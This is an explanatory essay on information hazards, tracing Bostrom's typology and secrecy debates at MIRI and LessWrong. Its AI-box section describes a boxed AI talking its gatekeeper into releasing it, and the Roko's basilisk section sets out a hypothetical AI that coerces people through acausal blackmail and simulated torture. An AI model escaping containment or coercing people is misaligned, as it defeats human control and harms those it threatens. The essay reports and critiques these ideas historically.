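# Information hazards and secrecy at MIRI and on LessWrong

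## What is an information hazard, and who took up the term?

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. Instructions for building a weapon are the clearest example, but the term also covers bad news, spoiled endings and secrets that endanger whoever knows them. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted such hazards into more than thirty classes.

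Members of the forum LessWrong took up the term, as did researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They usually shortened it to "infohazard". In 2010 LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted a post in which a user called Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it. The term later entered the forum's rules. In 2018 MIRI's leaders decided to keep most of the institute's research private.

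It is less clear whether the vocabulary changed anything. A new word can change how people act, by alerting them to a danger they would have missed or by giving them a respectable reason to keep quiet. It can also just name habits they already had. The dates alone are inconclusive, because Bostrom published *Information Hazards* the year after the deletion, but his 2009 draft already contained the definition.

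### Oxford, the Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005, at first for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by his colleague Anders Sandberg (2024), describes a group drawn from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics that worked on large questions about where civilization is heading. A central question was existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or loses its long-term potential. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and shortly before the pandemic it had around 40 staff. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, quotes its parting statement on "increasing administrative headwinds"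 from the faculty. Sandberg lists information hazards among the institute's foundational concepts, and he and other colleagues later applied the idea to biotechnology.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI. He then came to fear that machines smarter than people would be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger in Silicon Valley. It changed its name to MIRI in January 2013.

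LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that began in November 2006. Sandberg counts the blog as part of FHI's outreach, while LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* names Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its principal contributors. The two descriptions are compatible, since an early list of contributors in Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* includes Bostrom and Sandberg as well as Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky seeded LessWrong with his own posts in February 2009, and ordinary members could post from early March.

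According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote about rationality because he had made slower progress on AI safety than he wanted. He set out to teach the reasoning skills he thought the work required, hoping that a lasting community would find and train new researchers. The forum was busiest between 2011 and 2013 and nearly emptied in 2016 and 2017. According to the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong's present team has worked under the name Lightcone Infrastructure since 2021.

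The same few people recur throughout this history. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk and wrote two chapters for the book of the same name, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Late that year, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on Overcoming Bias how abruptly AI might outgrow human control. MIRI published the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), whose front matter lists Hanson as affiliated with FHI and Yudkowsky with MIRI. The launch notice for LessWrong, which Rice quotes, mentions discussions among "Robin, Nick, and myself", presumably Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute* calls FHI an affiliate of the forum. Ideas could therefore pass easily from Bostrom to LessWrong, and could also pass back. These ties make influence likely in general, but they aren't evidence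 that a particular paper led to a particular decision.

### The definition

Bostrom wanted to catalogue the harms that true information can do and give people a vocabulary for discussing the ones they tend to overlook. He starts from the usual presumption that knowledge is good and should be shared, and observes that hardly anyone admits to being an obscurantist. Even a creationist who opposes the teaching of evolution thinks the theory is false, and so can agree that schools should teach the truth. But people also openly preserve ignorance in many settings. Courts keep some information from jurors to protect their impartiality, journals hide the names of reviewers, and firms guard trade secrets.

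He defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The term therefore refers to the risk that the information creates, rather than to the information itself. Even a document in a locked safe can pose an information hazard, because it might get out. The information can harm people directly, as bad news does, or help someone else to harm them.

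Bostrom deliberately limits the term to true information. Someone who wrongly believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe may well come to harm, but Bostrom thinks most such cases are obvious and leaves them out. He also excludes orders, such as a dictator's command to invade, because the harm comes from the command rather than from any knowledge it conveys.

Whether information counts as a hazard can depend on whose interests are at stake. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, they can harm him by arresting him. Bostrom would not call that a risk if the arrest is right, although it is one from the criminal's point of view.

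Bostrom's definition has no threshold of severity, so a film's ending and the genome of a lethal virus both qualify. He does not try to estimate how common or serious the various harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, though he writes that anyone considering a policy would have to do that first. Calling something an information hazard in his sense therefore means only that some truth might hurt someone. It does not specify who would be hurt, how badly, or whether anyone should keep quiet about it.

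### Six modes of transfer

Bostrom classifies information hazards both by how the information is transmitted and by the harm it does. He meant the two schemes to overlap, so that a single disclosure falls under both.

The most obvious kind of information hazard Bostrom describes is the data hazard, where the danger lies in specifics such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. Bostrom's example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb, an idea from which a well-prepared team can work out the rest. Merely showing that a bomb works can also be hazardous, because rivals then know that their own effort need not be futile and are more likely to try.

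An attention hazard can arise from material that is already public. Bostrom points out that an attacker has to search among countless ways of doing harm for the most effective one. If officials and scientists concentrate their public discussion on defense against viral attack, they tell the attacker that viruses look more promising than explosives or chemicals, and so do part of the search for him. The better the defenders are at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more an attacker can learn by listening. The fact that something is already on the internet is therefore not a complete defense of repeating it.

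The argument applies to every discussion of safety, including Bostrom's own. He concedes that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, since people who have a good idea are tempted to share it. In response, he says only that "one likes to believe" such work reduces risk on balance, which he presents as a hope.

The other modes are less direct. A template hazard arises when people imitate what they see, such as a bad role model or a rival firm's structure. A signaling hazard arises from what communicating reveals about the person doing it. A serious scholar who works on a subject that attracts crackpots, for example, may undeservedly lose reputation. If able scholars avoid the subject for that reason, society loses the research. Bostrom had reason to know this, since many of FHI's topics, Sandberg recalled, "once elicited sneers of derision". An evocation hazard depends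 on presentation, since a vivid account of an event can stir up states of mind that a dry report would not.

### Six groups of effects

The second scheme is much longer. The table gives the six groups, the classes that Bostrom puts in each, and one of his examples.

| Group | Classes of hazard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Competitiveness, enemy, intellectual property, commitment, knowing-too-much | A blackmailer's target learns of the threat |
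| Risks to social organization and markets | Norm, information asymmetry, unveiling, recognition | Sellers know which used cars are bad, so buyers will not pay the price of a good one |
| Risks of irrationality and error | Ideological, distraction and temptation, role model, biasing, de-biasing, neuropsychological, information-burying | A recovering alcoholic reads a loving description of a great wine |
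| Risks to valuable states and activities | Psychological reaction, disappointment, spoiler, mindset, belief-constituted value, embarrassment | Bostrom's grandfather drops hints about a soccer match his son has yet to watch |
| Risks from information technology systems | Information system, infrastructure failure, infrastructure misuse, artificial intelligence | A later government inherits a database of citizens and turns it on dissidents |
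| Risks from development | Development | Basic research in physics prepares the way for the atomic bomb |

In a commitment hazard, a person is harmed by their own knowledge, whereas most adversarial risks arise when an enemy or competitor learns something and grows stronger. For example, a blackmailer may threaten to release an embarrassing fact, but the target can't give in to a threat she doesn't know about. Once she learns of it, she can, and this gives the blackmailer leverage over her.

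Bostrom pairs this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't judge the distance well enough to swerve reliably at the last moment. If the opponent sees the blindfold and would rather lose than crash, he has to give way. The blindfolded driver wins because he can't see the road, and he would lose if his view were restored. Bostrom says more generally that a commitment hazard exists where obtaining some information weakens a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action.

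He extends the point to nuclear strategy, borrowing from the economist Thomas Schelling. Hardly anyone would believe a threat to launch a first strike, since carrying it out would be ruinous. A threat to raise the chance of war a little, say by starting a skirmish that might get out of hand, is less dangerous to carry out and so easier to believe. This kind of threat works only while neither side knows how a crisis would end, so information that removed the uncertainty would make the threat ineffective.

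A knowing-too-much hazard also harms the person who has the knowledge, but through the actions of other people. Bostrom's main example is the death of Nadezhda Alliluyeva, Stalin's second wife, in 1932. She had apparently killed herself after a quarrel with her husband, but the authorities blamed appendicitis because a suicide was politically embarrassing. Those who had found the body were now in danger because they knew otherwise. Two doctors who had refused to sign the false certificate were later put to death after an allegedly unrelated trial. A reputation for knowledge can also be enough to put someone in danger. In early modern Europe, a woman whose neighbors believed she knew about the occult or birth control may have been more likely to be accused of witchcraft.

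Norm hazards threaten expectations that many people share. Honest, trusting people tend to prosper where corruption is rare but are easy victims where it is common, so each person's best policy depends on what she expects from everyone else. An accurate report that corruption is widespread can therefore spread it further by persuading honest people that they are the only ones left. Money also depends on shared expectations, so heavy printing or counterfeiting can ruin a currency.

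Bostrom uses a numerical example to show that a group can do worse when its members have more true information and use it sensibly. Hundreds of fans are driving to the Glastonbury music festival and reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a vague memory that gives her a 2/3 chance of choosing correctly. The first two cars turn right. The third driver's memory favors left, but he compares the chance that he is wrong, 1/3, with the chance that both cars ahead are wrong, 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and turns right. (A full Bayesian calculation also favors right, at odds of two to one, provided the second driver followed her own memory.) Everyone behind him reasons the same way, so there is a 1/9 chance that every car goes the wrong way and the organizers cancel the festival. If thick fog had hidden the cars ahead, each driver would have relied on memory, about two thirds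 of the fans would almost certainly have arrived, and the festival would have gone ahead.

Bostrom's risks of irrationality and error include a class of harms that depend on how human brains happen to work. He mentions the "motif of harmful sensation", the old literary idea that merely seeing or hearing something can injure a person, as the sight of Medusa did. His real example is photosensitive epilepsy. In 1997 an explosion drawn with strobe effects in a Japanese cartoon sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance. Messages that hurt whoever takes them in are only a small part of the typology.

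Psychological reaction hazards are much more ordinary. In Bostrom's example, a mother is dying while her only son fights in a distant war. He dies first, and a letter with the news is on its way. She will spend her last days in despair if it arrives quickly, but die in peace if it is delayed. Learning of his death is a separate misfortune from the death itself, and only the learning is an information hazard. Bostrom does not conclude that someone should hide the letter, because disclosure can be right even when the hazard is severe. The mother may need to change her will, a habit of concealing bad news would erode trust, and on some theories of well-being her life goes worse if she is ignorant of something so central to it.

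Development hazards are the largest in scale. They arise when progress in a field of knowledge creates capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom. The physicists who worked on quantum theory and particles before the Second World War laid the foundations of the Manhattan Project, many of them for the joy of discovery, and the bombs dropped on Japan killed perhaps 200,000 people. Bostrom avoids a simple verdict on the bomb's makers, who had reason to fear that Hitler would build one first. Bostrom reports that Richard Feynman thought his decision to join was justified, but blamed himself for not reconsidering once Germany could no longer build a bomb. Bostrom thinks that for scientists today, who know this history, carelessness would probably be "culpable abrogation of moral responsibility".

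He has biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI in mind. He notes that progress in AI may draw on neuroscience, computer science and the foundations of probability theory, so a dangerous capability can grow out of work that looks harmless. He adds that a development is not bad on balance just because it carries a risk.

Under the heading of enemy hazards, Bostrom also argues that a country far ahead in weapons may do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable margin. Secrets may leak faster as the gap widens, and new inventions would then do little to lengthen the lead while bringing both sides sooner to more destructive weapons. Bostrom offers no data for the assumption about leaks, and he words it as a possibility.

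Bostrom's table of classes places AI with information technology, and he describes a superintelligence that can only exchange text with human gatekeepers but hacks or talks its way out. He explains, however, that AI enters the typology as other dangerous technologies do, through the knowledge that lets people build it. Its dangers are mostly not information system hazards, which concern things like viruses and network failures.

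### Suppression, secrecy and doing nothing

Bostrom does not analyze policy in the paper, though he writes in a footnote that he hopes to take up some of it in a companion piece. He does make several remarks about information hazards that lean toward restraint in responding. "In many cases, the best response is no response," he writes. He adds that the benefits of information may be so large that people still invest too little in finding and sharing it, even after counting every hazard, and that ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater.

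When an information hazard needs a response, censorship and secrecy are only two of the options. People can put less effort into discovering certain things, as when a filmgoer skips the reviews. If partial information causes the problem, more information may solve it. In other cases, changing the format or context is enough. Policy changes can also remove a hazard. For example, publicly funded health care for everyone would end the problem of patients knowing more about their own risks than their insurers do.

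Bostrom is wary of suppression. An opponent who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and study it harder, and a banned book often finds more readers. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which he considers rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom's warning is about clumsy attempts, and one bestseller is weak evidence for any wider claim. The known cases will also tend to be failures, because successful suppression leaves few traces. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it is strongest where the audience can see that somebody has removed something.

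Bostrom also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote of a culture in which "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". Insiders whose power comes from classified material will naturally believe that publishing it endangers the nation. Kantrowitz also argued that a country that adopted openness unilaterally, at least in peacetime, would become militarily stronger. Bostrom draws the milder conclusion that outsiders often have reason to be skeptical when insiders ask for protection from scrutiny. A self-interested insider may still be right about a given secret.

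Bostrom ends the paper by describing two opposed attitudes, without choosing between them. Someone impressed by the catalogue might decide that universities are naive to pursue truth without qualification, and that society should choose which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which to impede. Since scholars favor their own fields, outsiders would have to take part in the choice. Someone else could accept every example and remain committed to free inquiry, because its record is good and attempts to control it are dangerous.

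He does point out that perhaps the best reason for uncompromising openness is itself an information hazard, which he classes as a norm hazard. Norms of seeking and reporting the truth are fragile, and they may give way if people allow themselves convenient exceptions. The typology therefore offers arguments both for and against censorship, and nobody could derive from it alone a decision to delete a post or withhold a result. If it influenced such decisions, it did so by giving people categories for thinking about them.

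### Yudkowsky in Bostrom's footnotes

Some of the ideas had come to Oxford from the Singularity Institute, including at least one harm in Bostrom's typology. Bostrom cites both chapters that Yudkowsky wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. One of them existed in draft by August 2006, under the institute's name, as *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's work for the claim that learning about biases can make a person's thinking worse by giving him clever replies to every objection, and uses this as an example of a biasing hazard.

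The other chapter is about AI as a factor in global risk. Bostrom cites it alongside his own earlier papers when he writes that machines with general intelligence beyond the human level would pose an existential risk. He cites it again when he lists AI among the dangerous fields of the future.

These are small debts in a paper with sixty footnotes. Neither the definition nor the passage on blackmail refers to Yudkowsky. Bostrom thanks twelve people for comments and discussions, but Yudkowsky is not one of them. Four of the twelve, Hanson, Sandberg, Rebecca Roache and Nick Shackel, had been on the early list of contributors to Overcoming Bias.

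## How were dangerous ideas handled in these circles before the paper appeared?

Yudkowsky was already withholding material in 2002, seven years before Bostrom's draft. He refused to publish the logs of a persuasion experiment, partly because other people might copy his method. In 2007 he warned that learning about biases can make a person reason worse. By January 2010 he was telling LessWrong readers that he would rather not discuss most of his progress on AI. People in these circles therefore worried about misuse, harm to the knower and speeding up a dangerous technology before Bostrom's typology came out. They had no common word for these worries and responded to each differently.

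### The AI-box transcripts

People often suggested to Yudkowsky that the builders of an advanced AI could keep it in sealed hardware and talk to it only by text. He answered that a mind much smarter than a human would persuade them to let it out. Some doubters said they couldn't imagine any argument that would work on them, so he offered a test. He would play the AI in a private chat lasting at least two hours, and the doubter would play the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

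Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean, for $20, that July. Both let him out. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game. Under these rules, the AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly, so tricking him into typing the right words doesn't count. Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both consent.

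On July 9, 2002, someone on a mailing list asked whether the AI-box conversations were still secret. Yudkowsky's email *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) gives two reasons why they were. He expected anyone who read a transcript to say that it wouldn't have convinced them, and he thought people who didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives its holder full control of a computer, so he was suggesting, perhaps half in jest, that he had found a way to control people and that others might use it.

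Only the remark about the password resembles Bostrom's idea of an information hazard. A reader who dismissed the transcript would have come to no harm but would have remained unpersuaded, and Yudkowsky wanted to win the argument. His web page setting out the experiment's rules doesn't mention the password. It repeats the point about doubters and adds that secrecy spares both players embarrassment over trickery or obstinacy.

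In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he wrote that people had begun offering him thousands of dollars to play, and that he accepted three more games. He won one, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He would say only that he had no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". His method failed in two games out of five, so it didn't work reliably, but even an unreliable way of manipulating people could do damage.

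The secrecy made the experiment weak as evidence. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal". Without a transcript, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to a good argument, to emotional pressure or to something that would have worked on nobody else. Yudkowsky quotes one internet user who wondered whether the tests were faked. Hal Finney, a reader, proposed a partial remedy: question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and publish that conversation. This would show how firmly the gatekeeper had made up his mind, while still letting Yudkowsky keep his method secret.

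### Would the institute publish its research?

The Singularity Institute hoped to build what it called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals would stay good for humanity, before anyone built an unfriendly one. It had a reason for secrecy, because an insight into how intelligence works might help a careless builder as much as a careful one. Yudkowsky told readers in a January 2010 Q&A that if this understanding spread widely enough, someone would use it to "throw together the much simpler AI that does destroy the world". He said it therefore had to stay within a group small enough to contain no defector.

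Yudkowsky also said in those answers that most of his real progress concerned "things I'd rather not talk about". The main exception was timeless decision theory, his account of how an agent should choose, which he had described on LessWrong. He didn't say why he preferred silence about the rest, but his remark about defectors suggests a reason. He gave these answers six months before Roko's post. Bostrom's draft already existed and could have influenced him, but he used none of its vocabulary.

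The institute had once supported open work on AI. In 2008 it and Novamente, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's company, gave seed money to OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship faded after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. Goertzel says the institute had decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and he doesn't mention any objection to the open code.

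On October 29, 2010 he published a critique, Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Readers influenced by the institute had filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail and so not kill everybody. The "Scary Idea" was that progress toward AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel had found no clear argument for this anywhere, so he assembled one from things he had heard and read:

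- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
- An AI that reached a certain level would be fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody could stop it, a process called a hard takeoff.
- A hard takeoff would probably end badly unless the AI's design was provably friendly from the start.

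Goertzel reasoned that anyone who fully accepted this should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish papers on the theory of building AGI. He gave the same belief as the reason the institute's researchers were attempting no practical AGI work. The conclusion about publishing is a critic's inference, though, and he quotes no policy against publishing. He wrote that his own GOLEM design, which needed far too much computing power to run, was closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the institute's team had come up with, or at least than "anything they have made public", which allowed for unpublished work.

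The disagreement depended largely on how likely a hard takeoff was. Goertzel thought one was possible, but very unlikely until an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He thought researchers would have time to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and then decide together whether to go further. If that is right, sharing results helps researchers learn from each other's experiments. But if an early system might suddenly escape control, a shared result could help somebody cause a catastrophe. Goertzel worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGI for destruction. That could also be an argument for secrecy, but he still wanted the work to proceed "carefully and openly".

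Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, favored openness for political reasons. He argued that open-source designs would encourage cooperation and reassure the public that experts it trusted were involved in the decisions. He was puzzled that the institute wanted strict constraints on AI design when its longtime leader had expressed contempt for politics, and he asked who would enforce the constraints if governments didn't.

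In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, told Jasen Murray and others from the institute that he saw few impressive achievements, such as patents, publications or commercial products (Karnofsky, 2011). They replied that they were trying to get into academic journals but were less sure about patents and products, because releasing knowledge "with general applicability for building AGI" could be dangerous and work against their mission.

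Karnofsky doubted that this was the right decision. He said a team with unique insights into AGI should be able to produce something useful in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation, which would earn it money and prestige and also show whether its insights were any good. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing the question and might change their minds. Both positions have merit. A better translation program could well rest on a method with wider uses, but a group that never exposes its ideas to an outside test may not notice that they are bad. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director later that year, afterwards wrote that Murray's answers had not represented its positions well, though he was discussing plans for new funding at the time.

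GiveWell (2011) also published an exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. Tallinn wanted the institute to produce more tools for making AGI development safer, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut a system down if it behaved abnormally. Such tools would do little good unless AGI developers had them, so the institute could not keep all its work to itself.

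In December 2011 a LessWrong reader told Muehlhauser that he hoped to own a rigorous textbook on Friendly AI within fifteen years. Muehlhauser replied in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he would love to see one, but that it should leave out how to build highly dangerous AI. He compared this to withholding a scientist's instructions for making an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people, which he said hardly anyone would want published.

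He gave mostly practical reasons, unrelated to danger, for the institute's thin publication record. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were waiting for someone to write them up. Journals took between four months and two years to publish, and preparing an accepted article could take dozens of hours that researchers might spend on new ideas. He preferred blog posts and working papers, which are at least as public as a journal. Much of what looked like secrecy from outside was therefore probably due to a shortage of staff and a dislike of academic procedure.

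Some LessWrong readers worried that secrecy would make it hard to judge the progress of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. One commenter on *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, a LessWrong discussion, understood why the institute might want to keep its work secret but had given it only £10, partly because donors had "absolutely no idea" what their money achieved. Under Muehlhauser's answers, another predicted that the institute would consider most real progress too dangerous to release. Someone else said the institute needed evidence to attract money and researchers but might feel unable to show any. Someone on the institute's side replied that it could do quite a lot of research in the open and was writing a public document on open problems in Friendly AI. After Karnofsky published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Muehlhauser conceded that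 Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute hadn't addressed "in clear argumentative writing".

Bostrom's term "information hazard" appears in the institute's explanations around this time. Before the institute changed its name, a staff member told a LessWrong reader that it decided case by case what to keep secret and planned to discuss in public the questions that were "low-risk (in an information hazard sense)". The staff had told Karnofsky much the same thing without using the term, so in this case at least, the new term described a caution they already practiced.

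### The physicists' precedent

Nuclear physicists had faced a similar choice in 1939. Soon after the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb. He urged colleagues to withhold measurements that bore on whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring. Physicists in the United States began withholding papers on fission in 1940, after war had begun in Europe.

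Szilard knew which measurements mattered and whom he wanted to keep them from. The institute worried about insights it hadn't specified or, in many cases, hadn't yet had, and about anyone who might use them carelessly. A single refusal was enough to break Szilard's scheme, and the institute's plan for a small, loyal group addresses that weakness. But a small group can control only its own discoveries, and Joliot-Curie's team had made its measurements independently.

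Neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser mentioned Szilard in their answers to readers in 2010 and 2011. Muehlhauser's comparison was to a virus. Yudkowsky brought up the wartime atomic race while discussing whether a good cause can justify ruthless methods, which he doubted. His example was Knut Haukelid, who sank a civilian ferry to keep its cargo of deuterium from the Nazis.

### Knowledge that harms the knower

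In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, published on April 4, 2007, Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that experts who claim to be 99 percent sure are right only about 70 percent of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this skepticism to herself as well. She was delighted and said she would use it all the time.

Yudkowsky worried that people use knowledge of biases selectively. Someone who has learned a list of biases can find one in any argument she dislikes, and she may never think to look for them in her own. The more she learns, the harder it becomes to change her mind. He wrote that a perfect reasoner would never expect to be worse off for having more information, but that people aren't perfect reasoners. He cited work by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to this one-sided skepticism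 because they had more counterarguments available. A commenter later noted that few other studies had shown the effect.

Yudkowsky changed the order in which he taught the research on biases rather than proposing to hide it. Before he mentioned overconfidence, he warned his audience about clever people who argue themselves into error, and in one lecture he spent half an hour on the warning. Bostrom cites him on this danger in the typology.

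The LessWrong Wiki's *Dangerous knowledge* summarizes the essay and adds a related problem, described by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues in 2007. A public campaign that corrects a myth has to repeat it. People may later remember only that they have heard the claim somewhere and take its familiarity as a sign that it is true, so even an accurate correction can leave them with a false belief.

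The wiki page is undated and links to an entry on information hazards, so it can't show what members called such knowledge before they had Bostrom's term. *Dangerous Knowledge*, a later version by Nesov, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues, keeps the same narrow subject. In both versions the harm is bad reasoning, which better teaching can reduce.

Science fiction had a far more drastic kind of harmful knowledge. In David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988), researchers have discovered computer-generated images that kill whoever sees them. The human brain can't process the pattern and crashes, as a program may on bad input. A terrorist stencils one of the images on walls at night, wearing goggles that distort his view of it. Such images are called basilisks, after the legendary creature that could kill with a glance.

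It isn't clear who first brought the word "basilisk" to LessWrong, where it is best known from Roko's argument of July 2010. The word implies a different kind of danger from the one in Yudkowsky's essay. A student who is warned about biases can then study them with more care, but nobody can safely look at a basilisk to find out whether it is one, so somebody else has to decide whether the student may see it.

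## What happened after Roko's post of July 2010?

Roko published his argument on LessWrong on July 23, 2010. Within hours Yudkowsky attacked it in a comment, deleted the post and banned the subject. The ban lasted about five years. Most members who have given an opinion thought the argument was wrong. The ban made the argument famous and left outsiders to guess why anyone would want to hide it.

### The argument

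According to *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki hostile to much of LessWrong's thinking, Roko was a prolific and respected LessWrong member and an intern at the Singularity Institute. On July 22 he wrote about people who wanted to give everything they had to preventing human extinction and felt guilty about neglecting their loved ones. The next day, in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", he used two of Yudkowsky's ideas to argue that such people might be in danger from the AI they were funding.

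One of these ideas was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer about their values, and then act on that. Roko assumed that such an AI would reason like a utilitarian and accept harm to a few people for a larger benefit to everyone.

The other was timeless decision theory. Suppose two players must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing). Under causal decision theory, the most popular account among specialists, only what a choice causes matters, so the theory recommends defecting. But if the other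 player is an exact copy, the two will always choose alike, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Under Yudkowsky's theory, an agent should choose as if it were also settling what any copy or accurate prediction of its reasoning will do. Two agents who follow the theory, and know this about each other, can cooperate without communicating, even if they live centuries apart.

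Roko thought a threat might work in the same way. For example, an agent called Alice knows exactly how the program of a future agent called Bob will work. Bob will reward her if she leaves him a large sum of money and hurt her if she doesn't. Alice is certain that somebody will build Bob, so she pays.

Bob's reason for carrying out the threat is less obvious. By the time he exists, Alice has either paid or not, and punishing her would only waste his effort. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't bother, and Alice could see this in his program and keep her money. If he followed timeless decision theory, he might reason that his decision and Alice's prediction of it both come from the same program. If he would let her off, she would have expected that. He might therefore punish her, because only an agent who really would punish could have frightened her. This is acausal blackmail,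 a threat that works only because the victim predicts what the threatener will do, with no causal contact between them. Roko didn't invent the idea, which RationalWiki traces to a post that Stuart Armstrong wrote that March, drawing on an institute workshop where Yudkowsky had spoken.

Roko put a Friendly AI in Bob's place and its potential donors in Alice's. About 150,000 people die every day, and an AI that could have saved them would want people to have built it sooner. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risk but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing it. People who had never heard of the problem would be safe, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. Those who had thought about the AI's reasoning would make the best targets, since they could foresee the punishment, so by this logic reading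 Roko's post put people in more danger. Roko concluded that the future might be pleasant for people who ignored the problem and "a living hell" for perhaps the least generous half of those who worked on it.

The AI could punish even the dead by simulating them and torturing the simulations. This would frighten only someone who believes that a perfect copy of them would be them. RationalWiki attributes this view of identity to Yudkowsky and says that many of the people upset by the idea seem to share it.

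Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build an AI of this kind. A commenter called Gerard objected that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates sooner than donations. Roko agreed and said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would rule out threats against people trying to reduce existential risk.

But the post also offered donors a way to appease the AI. Roko accepted the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. On this view, anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch, so a donor could keep his side of the bargain for the price of a ticket by firmly committing to give any winnings to AI research. When someone asked Roko whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure".

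### Why the threat fails

Commenters at the time objected that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out its threat. Once it exists, nobody can help create it sooner, and torturing people for old failures would waste resources. This objection is conclusive if the AI follows causal decision theory. It is less conclusive if the AI follows timeless decision theory, because an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise even when it no longer benefits from doing so might also bind itself to carry out a threat.

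Even an agent of that kind would do best by bluffing. It benefits if Alice expects punishment, but carrying out the punishment would use up its own resources. Alice therefore has reason to worry only if she understands its program well enough to rule out a bluff. No human knows that much about a machine that nobody has designed yet. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed this way even on purpose. RationalWiki compares a human modelling such an agent to an ant modelling a human.

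Alice can also refuse all blackmail. If Bob can predict her, he will foresee the refusal and have no reason to threaten her. If he can't predict her, their decisions aren't linked and the scheme doesn't start. She can still accept bargains that benefit both sides. This is good advice, but Yudkowsky had not finished formalizing his theory, and nobody had proved that an agent who followed it would resist blackmail.

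Roko's AI is also only one of countless possible AIs, and another might punish people who helped the first. Philosophers make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because unbelief risks an infinite loss. They point out that a different god might punish believers. RationalWiki reports that Yudkowsky raised the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion, and that Roko himself accepted the comparison with Pascal in 2020.

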